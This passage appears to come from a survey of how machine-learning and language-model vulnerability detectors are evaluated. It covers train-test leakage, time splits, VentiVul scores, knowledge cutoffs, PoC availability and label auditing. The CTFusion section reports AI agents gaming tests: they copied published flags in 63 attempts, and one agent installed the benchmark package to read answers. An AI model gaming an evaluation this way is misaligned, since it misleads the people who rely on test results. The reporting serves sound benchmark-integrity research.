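A vulnerability can involve several functions. CVE-2014-3647, in the Linux kernel, arose from how a group of functions that call one another changed the address of the next instruction and handled failures. A dataset stores each function as a separate sample, so a random split can put some of them in the training set and the rest in the test set. No real team could train on some of these functions while the others were still unknown, because the same report reveals them all.

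Sejfia, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Improved Deep Learning-based Vulnerability Detection*, counted how often parts of the same vulnerability appear in both training and test sets. In the part of ReVeal's data that they could trace, 22% of the vulnerabilities spanned several functions and accounted for 55% of the vulnerable functions. Over 30 random splits, about 95% of these multi-function vulnerabilities had functions in both the training and test sets. In LineVul's data, 36% of the vulnerabilities with several parts appeared in all three of the training, validation and test sets.

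They then retrained the detectors with each vulnerability kept whole.

| | Recall, parts scattered | Recall, parts together | Precision, parts scattered | Precision, parts together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReVeal | 91% | 87% | 49% | 51% |
| LineVul | 87% | 91% | 99% | 54% |

LineVul's loss of precision is weaker evidence of leakage than it looks, because the retraining also changed the balance of its training set. Sejfia and colleagues balanced the set by counting whole vulnerabilities instead of functions, which raised the proportion of vulnerable functions. A model trained on a higher proportion of vulnerable examples tends to flag more code, which would raise recall and lower precision even without any leak. The scores of a third detector, DeepWukong, changed little, but its dataset lacked the information needed to reliably identify vulnerabilities with several parts. The case for keeping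 a vulnerability's parts together therefore rests more on how vulnerabilities are disclosed than on these scores.

Copies of the same mistake in several functions cause a similar leak between training and test data. For example, one QEMU patch corrected the same faulty length check in six functions. Sejfia and colleagues treat these as separate occurrences because each function is vulnerable independently. But if the test is meant to measure detection of new flaws, training on three of these functions and testing on the other three would be little better than testing on duplicates.

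A time split prevents most of this automatically, since the parts usually share a date. Ding and colleagues also required all samples from one commit to stay in the same set. That rule can still fail at the cut-off if a flaw takes more than one patch to fix. The Linux flaw took two, and Ding and colleagues found a CVE in the Devign data whose two fixing commits had put the same function in both the training and test sets. Grouping samples by CVE is therefore safer than grouping them by commit.

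### Exploits in successive periods

The same questions apply to inputs. *From Coverage to Causes*, which studies a classifier for Chrome's JavaScript engine V8, divided its PoCs into four periods by date, trained on one period and tested on the next. It reports over 85% precision with under 1% false alarms on 160 PoCs, but 29 of these came from before December 2022 and were used only for training, so the tests covered 131.

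The classifier combines 115 features of the program's code with 49 features from logs that V8 writes as it runs the program. The study also tested the code features alone.

| Test period | PoCs | Precision, all features | Recall, all features | Precision, code only | Recall, code only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2022 to Aug 2023 | 46 | 89% | 52% | 29% | 28% |
| Sep 2023 to May 2024 | 48 | 94% | 81% | 72% | 71% |
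| Jun 2024 to Mar 2025 | 37 | 74% | 70% | 26% | 50% |

The headline precision is the average over the three periods. The PoCs are properly ordered in time, but later information and information about the label could have entered by other routes.

The training and test data may share some harmless programs. For each period, the harmless programs came from the official test suite for the last stable version of V8. Successive versions of a test suite normally share most of their files, and the study does not describe removing duplicates. The four periods contain 8,498 harmless programs in total, while another experiment in the same paper uses about 3,000, which suggests that many recur. If so, the classifier had trained on much of the harmless half of its test, and its very low false-alarm rate is partly due to memorizing those programs.

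The study also discarded test files containing words such as "regress", "bug" or "crash", which was a sensible way to avoid labeling an old exploit as harmless. But tests written after a bug are probably the harmless programs that most resemble PoCs, so removing them also made the classes easier to separate.

Later information can also leak through the features. The study gave GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, 30 PoCs with their bug reports and asked it to propose code patterns that indicate danger. Those 30 were not among the 160, but they were sampled at random from the whole collection, with no stated limit on their dates. Patterns from a 2024 exploit could therefore have shaped a classifier that the study tested on exploits from 2023. GPT-4.1's training data may also have included public reports about the test PoCs. The study guarded against this at one step, by withholding a PoC's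 source code when it asked the model to classify that PoC from its features. The leak is probably small, because the patterns are meant to be general and people removed those that fitted only one case.

The run-time features raise a more serious doubt. To collect them, the study ran each PoC on older versions of V8 with the special settings given in its bug report, looking for a crash. The logs of the malicious class therefore come from runs that reproduced the flaw. The paper does not say whether the harmless programs ran with the same settings. The classifier could have learned to recognize the settings or the effects of the crash, and anyone who has run a program to collect these logs already knows whether it crashed. A filter that must decide before running the program can use only the code, and the results in the code-only columns are much weaker.

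The classifier is intended, however, to guide a fuzzer towards promising inputs that have not crashed yet. The study tested this use on a 2023 version of V8, with features and training data from an earlier version. The guided fuzzer found two crashes within 24 hours. Two of three competing fuzzers found one each, after 87 and 94 hours, and the third found none in 96 hours. All the guided fuzzer's crashes in that trial were variants of bugs already reported. The time separation is sound, but there were too few crashes to establish how large the guided fuzzer's advantage is.

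### Measurements taken too late

Correct label dates do not prevent leakage if the features contain information from after the time of prediction. Kato and colleagues predict whether the changes made to a project on a given day introduced a vulnerability, partly from how much of the new code OSS-Fuzz has run. Each day's coverage report appears after that day's fuzzing. OSS-Fuzz detected 16.1% of the 968 vulnerabilities in the study on the day they entered the code, and for these the report may include the run that exposed the flaw. Kato and colleagues acknowledge that this could inflate their results.

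They also split the data by project, training on 14 and testing on the fifteenth. The test days stay in chronological order, but this doesn't affect the predictions because the model stays fixed throughout, and the training projects can include later years than the test days. The design therefore measures how well a model transfers to an unfamiliar project, which is useful for a newcomer to OSS-Fuzz, but not how well it predicts the future. The best version had an AUC of 74%, and about 6% of the days it flagged had introduced a known vulnerability, compared with 2.3% of all days.

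### Rules from malware detection

Researchers who detect malicious Android apps met the problem of time earlier and wrote down explicit rules for it. TESSERACT, a framework that Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues published in 2019, requires three things of a test:

- Every training sample must be older than every test sample.
- Within each test period, the malicious and harmless samples must come from the same period.
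- The share of malicious samples in the test must match the share in real use, which they put at about 10% for Android apps.

The rule about order also applies to vulnerabilities, but it needs a more careful definition of age. An app has one date of first appearance, while a vulnerability has the several dates in the example above, and its label can change long after the code appears. Researchers therefore need to restore the labels that people had at the training date as well as order the samples. The rules for apps also don't have to deal with scattered parts, because an app is a single sample.

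The same-period rule applies unchanged to vulnerability detectors. If the harmless apps are older than the malware, a classifier can succeed by recognising old programming habits. Paramitha and colleagues satisfy the rule because their faulty and harmless functions come from the same commits. The V8 study satisfies it only nominally, because each test suite belongs to a version from the right period but contains tests accumulated over many years. The typical harmless program may therefore be much older than the PoCs beside it.

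The principle for the class ratio also applies to vulnerability detection, but 10% is too high, because vulnerable functions are far rarer than that in whole codebases and PoCs make up about 2% of the V8 tests. In the last V8 period, a precision of 74% corresponds to about nine false alarms among 2,064 harmless programs. If only one program in a thousand were malicious, the same error rates would give a precision of about 14%.

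TESSERACT also plots a detector's score over successive test periods to show any gradual decline, and summarises the curve by the area under it. This works well with thousands of apps in each period. With 37 PoCs, a recall of 70% has a standard error of about 7.5 percentage points, so the fall from 81% to 70% in the V8 study could easily be due to chance.

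## How do current detectors do on vulnerabilities disclosed after their training?

After their cross-tests on older datasets, Lu and Lagaisse tested the same trained versions of LineVul and ReVeal on vulnerabilities disclosed on or after 1 May 2025. They also tested four language models released before that date. Most scores were close to those of a detector that flags every function. Agents that can read a whole project have done much better, but on different tasks, and their testers had to rule out that the model had already been exposed to the answers.

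### 200 flaws from Linux and Chromium

The test set, VentiVul, covers 100 CVEs from the Linux kernel and 100 from Chromium. For each project, Lu and Lagaisse went through the entries in the US National Vulnerability Database in order of disclosure, keeping those with working links, a fix that changed C or C++ code, and a named weakness type, until they had 100. They left out fixes with many unrelated changes, which would have made the labels unreliable. They set the size in advance and did not choose entries based on any model's performance.

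For each CVE, they collected the affected functions before and after the fix, which gave 263 pairs. They then added the other functions in the same source files, which count as harmless by default, for a total of 13,326 functions.

Precision, recall and F1 use all 13,326 functions. Two further metrics use only the flaws and their fixes:

CVE detection rate = CVEs with at least one vulnerable function flagged / all CVEs

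patch-pair accuracy = pairs with the vulnerable version flagged and the patched version let through / all pairs

Suppose a CVE affects two functions, and a detector flags both vulnerable versions and one of the patched versions. It has detected the CVE, but it got only one of the two vulnerable-patched pairs right.

A detector that flags everything has a CVE detection rate of 100% and a patch-pair accuracy of 0%. Tossing a coin for each function would give a patch-pair accuracy of about 25%, because one of the four equally likely outcomes is correct. A score far below 25% usually means that the detector gives both versions the same answer, and doesn't show that it picks out the vulnerable version less often than chance. To tell whether its few correct pairs are more than luck, a reader would also need the number of pairs it got backwards, which Lu and Lagaisse do not report.

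### Scores close to flagging everything

Of VentiVul's 13,326 functions, 263 (1.97%) are vulnerable, so flagging every function gives an F1 of 3.9% (2 × 0.0197 / 1.0197). The table compares this baseline with the trained detectors, with all figures in percent.

| Detector and training set | Precision | Recall | F1 | CVE detection rate | Patch-pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging every function | 2.0 | 100 | 3.9 | 100 | 0 |
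| LineVul, Devign | 2.0 | 100 | 3.9 | 100 | 0 |
| LineVul, ICVul | 2.2 | 65.0 | 4.3 | 73.0 | 5.3 |
| LineVul, Juliet | 2.3 | 81.4 | 4.4 | 82.0 | 1.5 |
| LineVul, BigVul | 3.8 | 35.0 | 6.9 | 38.0 | 2.3 |
| ReVeal, ICVul | 1.8 | 93.9 | 3.5 | 94.6 | 0 |
| ReVeal, Devign | 2.0 | 99.2 | 3.9 | 99.1 | 0.8 |
| ReVeal, Juliet | 2.1 | 61.8 | 4.0 | 63.1 | 4.6 |
| ReVeal, BigVul | 5.3 | 24.4 | 8.7 | 27.0 | 5.3 |

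LineVul trained on Devign flagged every vulnerable function, but judging by its 3.4% accuracy, it correctly labeled only about 190 of the 13,063 harmless functions. The LineVul versions trained on ICVul and Juliet beat the baseline of flagging every function by about half a point or less. Only the two detectors trained on BigVul did clearly better than that baseline.

ReVeal needs a slightly different baseline because its preprocessing failed on many functions, and Lu and Lagaisse scored it only on the rest. Judging from the published percentages, it handled 131 of the 263 vulnerable functions, and only 14 of the 100 Chromium CVEs. About 1.8% of the functions it could process were vulnerable, so flagging all of them would give an F1 of 3.5%. The ICVul version matches that figure, and the Devign and Juliet versions score less than half a percentage point higher. ReVeal's best F1, 8.7%, almost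 entirely reflects its performance on Linux functions.

When trained on BigVul, LineVul caught 92 vulnerable functions, all of them in Chromium and none in Linux. It also raised about 2,300 false alarms, or about 25 for every vulnerable function it caught. In Chromium it did better than chance, flagging 63% of the vulnerable functions and at most a third of the harmless ones. But it also flagged the patched version of 86 of the 92 functions it caught, which suggests that it mostly recognised the kind of code that tends to contain flaws rather than the flaws themselves.

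This detector's F1 fell from 91% on BigVul's test set to 6.9% on VentiVul. The lower share of vulnerable functions in VentiVul explains very little of the fall. Given the detector's precision and recall on BigVul, a drop in that share from 5.6% to 2% would reduce F1 only to about 89%. The passage of time may not explain much either, because the same detector had already failed on older functions from other datasets. These detectors do fail on new flaws, but VentiVul differs from BigVul in its projects, labels and choice of harmless functions as well as its dates, so the results don't show that the detectors fail because the flaws are new.

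### Language models with one function and a short answer

The four language models had between 16 and 32 billion parameters and were not trained on the task. Lu and Lagaisse asked them whether each function contained a vulnerability, using three kinds of prompt. The first contained only the question, the second added a few labeled examples, and the third listed things to consider, such as whether an attacker controls the input. In the table, unreadable answers count as wrong, and all scores are percentages.

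| Model | Released | F1, plain question | F1, with examples | F1, guided | Best patch-pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | June 2024 | 4.3 | 3.6 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | November 2024 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | January 2025 | 4.1 | 5.4 | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | April 2025 | 3.1 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

The scores below 3.9% are not necessarily worse than guessing. A detector that flags a random 5% of functions would have an F1 of 2.8%, and Qwen3 detected only 5% of the CVEs when asked the plain question. Unreadable answers also lowered some scores. Qwen2.5-Coder's F1 with the guided prompt was 3.0% when answers the software couldn't read counted as mistakes, and 8.2% when they were excluded.

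The set-up gave the models little chance to reason. They had to reply with a single label in a fixed format, even under the guided prompt, and could write at most 384 tokens (a few hundred words). Lu and Lagaisse also turned off Qwen3's thinking mode, in which it works through a problem before answering. These choices made the comparison with the trained detectors fairer, but the results provide little evidence of what the models could do with more time. All four models were small for their period and are old by the standards of late 2026.

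The one-function limit matters more for some flaws than for others. The fix for CVE-2025-37791, a Linux flaw that could corrupt memory, adds a single character to one line, and a careful reader might spot the mistake from the function alone. The fix for CVE-2025-37777 changes two functions in two files, because the flaw depends on the order in which they release shared memory. A detector that reads only one of them lacks part of the evidence. Patch-pair accuracy may therefore be low partly because some pairs can't be judged from the code provided.

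### Why the knowledge cutoff matters

All the IBM classifiers' training data came from running the library release, so the age of that release set the dividing line. A language model's training data includes public code, and probably advisories, patches and articles about known flaws, so it may already contain the answer for an old vulnerability. The relevant date for a language model is therefore its knowledge cutoff, when its training data ends. A flaw disclosed after the cutoff can be a fair test even if the faulty code is much older and appears many times in the training data.

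Lu and Lagaisse could not find the training cutoffs of their four models, so they used the release dates instead. This is cautious, since a model cannot have been trained on anything published after its release. However, some of the VentiVul patches could have been online before the models were released, ahead of their CVE entries, and so could have been in the training data.

Training cutoffs are harder to establish for models that run on a company's servers. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) tested models on flaws in four web plugins, all disclosed between 15 September and 27 October 2025. It assumed that the models' cutoffs fell in the first half of 2025, but could not confirm this or exclude later updates. No model found the flaw disclosed on 15 September, which the paper cites as evidence against leakage. This evidence is weak, because a model could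 have learned about one of the other flaws, or could have been trained on a description of this one and still failed to recognise it in code.

*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) used versions of real projects from after August 2025, the reported cutoff of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for 21 of its 24 entries. Its researchers warn that these versions may still contain older code and that a reported cutoff does not guarantee that later material stayed out of training. They therefore read the logs of the models' work, and found no sign that the models had relied on CVE records or patches. Reading the logs can reveal that a model cited an advisory, but not that it recognised a flaw from memory and then wrote a plausible analysis.

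### Scores before and after the cutoff

If a model benefits from remembered answers, it should do better on flaws published before its training cutoff than on later ones. To allow this comparison, *JavaVulBench* (2026), a benchmark of Java vulnerabilities, sorts its test CVEs into a "risky" group published up to the model's cutoff and a "clean" group published afterwards, and reports F1 for the clean group separately. It makes a separate split for each model because a CVE that is clean for one model can be risky for a newer one.

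*PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison for penetration testing, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission. The benchmark has 346 tasks in 12 prepared scenarios and scores separate stages of the work, such as listing possible weaknesses and deciding which to try first. Across those stages, nine language models did not do consistently better on vulnerabilities from before their training cutoffs than on later ones.

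That result is reassuring about the benchmark, but it probably does not apply to vulnerability detection in general. Where a task depended on facts about a known vulnerability, Yang and colleagues gave those facts to every model, so remembering them helped less. One scenario depended on a flaw with no public record, and none of the nine models identified it. This is only one flaw, and the models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7, so the failure is weak evidence about newer models.

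*Calibration Without Comprehension* (2026) also found no measurable benefit from contamination. It tested eight released language models and 15 versions fine-tuned for the task on 834 samples of Linux kernel code. The models made much the same characteristic errors on code from before and after the cutoff. Its explanation is that models often had no real exposure to code dated before the cutoff. Of the samples counted as contaminated, 84% offered nothing useful to remember, for example because the vulnerable function did not appear in the earlier datasets.

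A comparison by date can also miss a real effect of memorisation. If a model has memorised 16% of the older samples, and this raises its accuracy on those samples by 30 percentage points, its average accuracy on the whole older group would rise by only about 5 points, which a small test could easily miss. Later flaws may also be harder or easier to detect than earlier ones for reasons unrelated to memory, which could conceal an advantage from memorisation or create a false one.

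### Tests with file names alone

A model may also have memorised the answers to standard test suites, which have been public for years. Korda and Evron (2026), in *OpenAnt*, describe this problem and a separate one, that file names may give the answers away. Juliet's file names include the type of weakness, so a model could name the type without reading the code. Korda and Evron, who work for a security vendor, therefore evaluated their own system by looking for unreported flaws in live projects. A model cannot have memorised flaws that nobody has reported, but such a test cannot measure recall.

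In *Sifting the Noise*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) tested whether three language models had memorised the labels in the OWASP Benchmark, a public set of 2,740 small Java programs, about half of them vulnerable. They gave the models only each program's numbered name and asked whether the program was vulnerable. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 51.6% of the time, GPT-5 51.0% and DeepSeek Chat 49.8%. Answering "vulnerable" every time would also have been right 51.6% of the time, so the models evidently could not recall the labels from the names. This check cannot rule out that they would recognise a program from its code.

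Xiong and Zhang also searched 15,636 records of agents' work for phrases such as "I've seen this before" and found no claim of earlier exposure. This is only weak evidence against it, since a model can use memorized information without producing such phrases.

An agent can also look up an answer during the test. Xiong and Zhang turned off web browsing where they could, so that an agent would not find the benchmark's answer sheet or a published fix. This did not seem to hurt performance in a trial on 50 harmless programs, where one agent correctly dismissed 43 of the false alarms without a browser and 41 with one. An agent could also find the fix in a project's version history if it has a recent copy of the project. Testers can avoid this by giving the agent only the files from before the fix, with the later history removed.

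### Tasks that nobody has published yet

The best protection against memorised answers is to test a model on a task before its solution is public. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) did this by entering agents in five live online capture-the-flag contests in 2025. In these contests, players break into prepared targets to find a secret string called a flag. All the agents shared one team account, and a program between them and the contest server forwarded only the first correct flag for each task. Each agent could therefore attempt every task from the start without distorting the scoreboard.

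Two agent systems, each running GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 2.5 Flash, had up to three attempts at each of 176 live tasks and at each task in NYU CTF Bench, a collection of contest tasks from 2017 to 2023, many of which have public solutions. On average, they solved 6.3% of the live tasks and 14.4% of the older ones. Each combination of model and agent solved between 9 and 17 of the live tasks.

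Lee and colleagues could not separate the effects of memorisation and difficulty. The contests had broadly similar public difficulty ratings, but each rating covers a whole event rather than a single task. They also told one agent system to rely on its own reasoning and not use anything it already knew about the task. With two of the models, it then solved 35 of 360 old tasks instead of 49. Some of the drop may have come from not using remembered solutions, but the instruction could also have discouraged the agent from using legitimate knowledge, and results vary from run to run.

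The evidence for cheating during the test is much clearer. When Lee and colleagues gave the same agent system a web search tool, its success rate on the old tasks rose from 12.6% to 24.1%. Its records contained 71 attempts to use published answers, 63 of which involved copying the flag. In one case, the agent installed the benchmark's software package, which contained every flag, and read the one it needed.

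The three models are too old for these success rates to indicate what current models can do. Contest tasks also contain flaws planted for players to find, so even a high score on live tasks would not directly measure how well a model detects developers' mistakes. The three models ranked in the same order on the old and live tasks, but they solved so few tasks that this could easily be luck.

### An agent that checks alerts

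Static analysis tools raise many false alarms, so Xiong and Zhang tested whether language models could decide which alerts were real. The best set-up combined Claude Sonnet 4 with SWE-agent, software that lets a model open files, search a project and run commands. It had an F1 of 95.5% on 50 alerts from five C and C++ projects. This is far higher than any score in VentiVul, but the task is different.

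This F1 measures how well the agent identifies false alarms, not vulnerabilities. The agent correctly dismissed 21 of the 22 false alarms and kept 27 of the 28 real alerts. Dismissing every alert would have given an F1 of 61%, a much higher baseline than VentiVul's 3.9%. Because the sample has only 22 false alarms, the true share that the agent would dismiss could plausibly be anywhere from about 77% to nearly 100%.

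Xiong and Zhang's test does not show that the agent can detect newly disclosed vulnerabilities. They chose projects in which OSS-Fuzz had recently found a vulnerability, and used each project as it stood just before the fix. The fixes dated from January to March 2026, 10 to 12 months after the model's cutoff. But the 50 alerts in the test were a random sample of all the alerts that the analyser CodeQL raised in those projects, not alerts about the newly fixed flaws. Much of the code may have been years old, and some alerts were about problems as minor as an unused variable.

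It does protect well against memorised answers, because two people labeled the 50 alerts for this study and their labels did not exist when the model was trained. They agreed on 43 alerts before discussing the rest, which suggests the task was not trivial. The agent agreed with their final labels on 48.

Most of the agent's advantage seems to have come from access to the whole project. The same model dismissed only 8 of the 22 false alarms when given the alert and the source file in a single prompt. It still dismissed only 8 when Xiong and Zhang added to the prompt all the files that the agent had opened during its successful runs. When they let the agent work step by step but confined it to one file, it got 22 of the 50 alerts right instead of 48, mostly because it could no longer reach a verdict. The agent apparently needed both to see the other files and to choose what to look at next.

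This advantage was not consistent. On 50 alerts from older Java projects, the same agent had an F1 of 70.6%, compared with 69.1% for the model in a single prompt. These scores were lower than those on the newer C and C++ code, even though the Java projects were public long before the cutoff and memory should have helped. The languages, alert types and labeling also differed, so comparing the two results can't isolate the effect of the cutoff.

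The agent also dismissed 314 of 1,411 real vulnerabilities in the OWASP Benchmark, or 22%. It dismissed about 1% of those that let an attacker alter a database query, but 85% of those that involved a weak hashing algorithm for protecting data. The agent only judges alerts that another tool has raised, so its score leaves out every vulnerability that tool missed.

### How much the surrounding code helps

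In *ChainVul*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at whether detectors fail because they lack the relevant code or because they cannot interpret it. Their benchmark has 1,000 real vulnerabilities from an existing dataset, mostly in C and C++. They did not select vulnerabilities by training cutoff date, so the scores may include some memorised answers. The benchmark is useful here for comparing different ways of running the same model.

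For each vulnerability, a language model and a code analysis tool traced the statements that cause the flaw, starting from the lines the fix changed. In about 60% of cases, the relevant code extended beyond what the fix changed. For these vulnerabilities, giving a model the extra code raised F1 by 7.5 to 13 points and paired accuracy by about 6 to 16 points. Paired accuracy requires a detector to report the flaw before the fix and not after it. A test that shows only the changed function therefore underestimates what a model could do with the rest of the code.

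Sun and colleagues also tested agents that could explore the whole project. In a check on 100 of the vulnerabilities, the agents had opened 96% of the key statements for the flaws they reported correctly and 87% for those they missed. Showing them only the relevant code hardly improved their scores. Most of their failures evidently came after they had found the relevant code.

The benefit of an agent depended on the model. With the same relevant code available in each case, DeepSeek-V4-Flash with its thinking mode off gained 11.7 points of F1 and 15 points of paired accuracy as an agent. GPT-5.5, a stronger model, lost about a point on each measure. This seems to conflict with Xiong and Zhang's finding that extra files in a single prompt did not help Claude Sonnet 4, but GPT-5.5 is a newer model. The inputs also differed, since ChainVul supplied a short selection of code chosen because it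 explained the flaw, while the earlier study supplied whole files.

ChainVul scores detectors more strictly than VentiVul, which gives credit for flagging a vulnerable function for any reason. A ChainVul report counts only if it identifies the key statements and the conditions that trigger the flaw. Sun and colleagues compared both scoring methods with human judgement on 400 reports. Counting every report as a correct detection agreed with human judgement in 35% to 58% of cases, depending on the model. Using GPT-5.5 to judge the reasons raised agreement to between 66% and 78%. GPT-5.5 was still wrong about a quarter of the time, and it was also one of the models under test. Replacing its verdicts with human ones on that sample left the ranking of the four models unchanged, so the comparisons between models are more dependable than the scores.

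## Which disclosed exploits can serve as test cases, and what do they leave out?

Lu and Lagaisse labeled VentiVul using CVE entries and patches, while the IBM group labeled its exploit test using PoC files that it ran. A patch can mislead a tester about where a flaw is, or whether there is one, in ways that a working PoC can't. But only some flaws have working PoCs, and those flaws are not typical.

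### From a catalogue entry to a working PoC

The unchecked copy into a 64-byte space that Nong and colleagues use as their example can be documented in several ways.

| Evidence | In the example | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE entry | The category "out-of-bounds write" and a severity | Someone assigned the flaw to a category | What is wrong in the code |
| Labeled function | The function marked "vulnerable" | Someone asserted that this function is vulnerable | Which line is wrong, whether an input can reach it, whether the label is right |
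| Patch | A new check that rejects lengths above 64 | A developer changed this code to address the flaw | Whether every changed line matters for security |
| PoC | A message that states a length of 65,535 | An input can trigger the flaw in the tested environment | Whether other inputs or paths can trigger it too |

Even in this small example, the fix may be incomplete. The function receives the size of the whole message but, even after the patch, never compares the stated length with it. A 10-byte message that states a length of 60 passes the new check, and the function then reads past the end of the message unless a caller has already rejected it. A dataset would list the patched function as harmless, and rerunning the PoC would not reveal the mistake because the new check rejects the PoC's input.

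Anyone with the right environment can check a PoC by running it. Nong and colleagues read 111 papers closely and found that 23 of 24 datasets of tests and exploits had independently checked labels, compared with only 14 of the 36 datasets of code samples that they could grade on this point. The difference is partly due to their scheme, which counts a successful run as a check. Running code is also poorly suited to revealing some weaknesses, such as a password written into the source code, which doesn't cause a crash.

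### Running the code behind 35,849 labels

In *VulValidate*, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested how often an attempt to trigger the flaw in a function labeled "vulnerable" succeeds. They covered every function with that label in BigVul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul, which all take their labels from security fixes.

For each function, an agent running Claude Opus 5 rebuilt the project as it stood just before and just after the fix. It worked out what the flaw might be, wrote an input or a small test program to trigger it, and revised its attempt after each failure. When an attempt succeeded, the agent repeated it on both versions under the same conditions. If the whole project would not build, the agent could compile just the function and the code it depends on.

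The agent confirmed a label only if a sanitizer or another suitable check exposed a real defect and the evidence tied that defect to the labeled function. It could not overturn a label just because it failed to trigger a defect. It had to pass seven checks, including proof that the disputed line had run, that the input targeted the suspected flaw and that the tool in use could have detected it. It also had to explain from the source code why the function was not at fault.

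| Outcome | BigVul | PrimeVul | DiverseVul | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label confirmed | 40.5% | 92.2% | 55.7% | 57.2% |
| Label overturned | 43.4% | 1.4% | 10.6% | 19.0% |
| Attempted, undecided | 13.6% | 6.2% | 32.3% | 22.3% |
| No usable run | 2.6% | 0.1% | 1.3% | 1.5% |

One fix in the compression library zstd shows how the wrong labels arise. The fix changed four functions, and BigVul labels all four vulnerable, although three gained only debugging messages. The agent triggered an out-of-bounds write in the fourth and overturned the other three labels. The CVE entry was also inaccurate, since it describes a race condition but the agent found a missing size check.

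The agent makes mistakes too. Zhang and Chen had two reviewers examine 581 of its decisions without seeing what it had decided. The reviewers' findings supported 273 of 300 confirmations (91%) and 272 of 281 overturned labels (97%). Both reviewers worked on the project and had helped define the criteria, so agreement with outsiders is a useful second check. On 92 BigVul functions that an earlier study had labeled by hand, the agent agreed with that study 77% of the time. Two earlier human studies also agreed with each other 77% of the time.

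In most of the disagreements, the agent found a defect in a function that the earlier study called secure. This is partly because "confirmed" means only that the function contains a defect someone can trigger. That defect may not be the one in the CVE entry, and an attacker may have no way to reach it.

The corrected labels change some of the scores in earlier sections. When Zhang and Chen rescored LineVul's predictions on BigVul, recall stayed near 81% but precision fell from 91% to 47%. Precision was 76% when they excluded the functions whose labels had been overturned, so those functions account for about two thirds of the drop. LineVul had evidently learned to flag functions changed by a security fix, whether or not they were vulnerable, and the old labels treated those flags as correct.

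Relying on executable evidence also introduces bias, because the corrected datasets leave out nearly 8,000 undecided functions in total, and these probably contain a disproportionate share of the flaws that are hard to trigger. A detector may therefore score higher on the remaining functions than it would on flaws in general.

### How scarce are working PoCs?

Nong and colleagues report that 78.9% of CVEs have no public proof of concept (PoC), a figure that comes from *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2025). Dang, Li and colleagues gathered 470,921 PoC reports from 13 databases and tried to match them to the 234,982 CVE entries that existed in July 2024. They found at least one report for 49,667 entries, or 21.1%.

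They matched reports to CVE entries by identifier, but only 18.5% of the reports had one. Some of the others may well demonstrate flaws that have CVE entries, because a researcher can publish a PoC before the entry exists and never go back to add the identifier. The databases also exclude sites that have closed, including one that the US National Vulnerability Database linked to 11,222 times. So the true share of CVEs without a public PoC is probably lower than 78.9%, but it may not be much lower, since more than half of the reports came from the bug trackers of Red Hat and PHP, and many of those without an identifier may describe ordinary bugs.

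However, the PoC in a report may not work. Dang and colleagues had security researchers try to reproduce 150 randomly chosen CVEs that had reports. The researchers reproduced 42 (28%) by following the reports alone, and a total of 118 (79%) after combining reports, filling in missing details and fixing errors. If those rates hold for all the matched entries, about 6% of CVEs have a PoC that works as published, and about 17% have one that an expert can get working.

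Flaws with PoCs are also not representative of flaws in general. Dang and colleagues found PoC reports for 44% of code injection flaws but 10% of out-of-bounds reads. Under an older severity scale, coverage was 30% for high-severity flaws and 11% for low-severity ones. An input classifier for a C library mostly has to deal with memory errors, and coverage varies widely even among those. It was 28% for flaws where a program uses memory it has already released, compared with 10% for out-of-bounds reads.

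Nong and colleagues also cite a benchmark that kept 23 working exploits after examining 448 CVEs, which makes working exploits look scarcer than the original study found. In that study, *VulnRepairEval*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 2,493 links for the 448 CVEs, all in Python projects, and used a language model to pick out pages with complete, runnable PoC code. The model identified such pages for 109 CVEs, and the group found only one false positive when they built and ran the PoCs. About 24% of the CVEs therefore had a working exploit online, close to Dang and colleagues' 21% for PoC reports of any quality. The 23 in the benchmark were later selected from this larger group to suit automated testing.

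Producing new evidence is also getting faster and cheaper. In Dang and colleagues' study, reproducing a flaw took an average of 3 hours if the proof of concept was a program and 5.5 hours if it was a list of steps. Zhang and Chen's agent took about 20 minutes per function, and the whole audit cost $60,000, or less than $2 per label.

### Real mistakes that a fuzzer found

OSS-Fuzz avoids much of this shortage because it saves the input that triggered each flaw. *ARVO* (Mei, Del Castillo and colleagues, 2026) turned its records into a collection of 6,138 flaws from 311 projects, mostly written in C and C++. As in the IBM training data, the flaws are developers' real mistakes and only the inputs are artificial.

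Mei and colleagues began with 8,921 issues that OSS-Fuzz had marked as security-related, reproducible and fixed. For each one, they rebuilt the project and its dependencies as they were at the time. They kept the issue only if the saved input crashed the vulnerable version but not the fixed one. They then searched the commits between the two versions for the change that stopped the crash.

This process showed that about 1,500 of the 10,440 original OSS-Fuzz records, or 14.5%, were wrong in some way. In more than 300 cases, the supposedly fixed project still crashed. OSS-Fuzz had credited the fix for one memory error to a README change made almost two years before the real fix.

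Mei and colleagues estimate that ARVO identifies the right patch 89.4% of the time. Most of the wrong patches stop the crash without fixing the flaw, for example by changing the fuzzing harness so that it no longer reaches the faulty code. A wrong patch would give a function-level detector a wrong label but would not affect an input classifier, which needs only the crashing file. The estimate comes from flaws that also appear in an older collection. These had 0.83 dependencies on average, compared with 4.05 across ARVO, so accuracy could be lower on projects with more dependencies.

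Only 221 of ARVO's flaws, or 3.6%, are linked to a CVE. Tests on ARVO and on the CVE catalogue therefore use almost entirely different flaws, even when they cover the same projects.

Several benchmarks for language-model agents draw on the same source. *CyberGym* (2025) contains 1,507 flaws from 188 projects. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) contains 920 flaws from 139 projects and requires an agent to find a flaw, demonstrate it and repair it. Its selection criteria were stricter than ARVO's because the researchers also needed to check that a repair had not broken the program.

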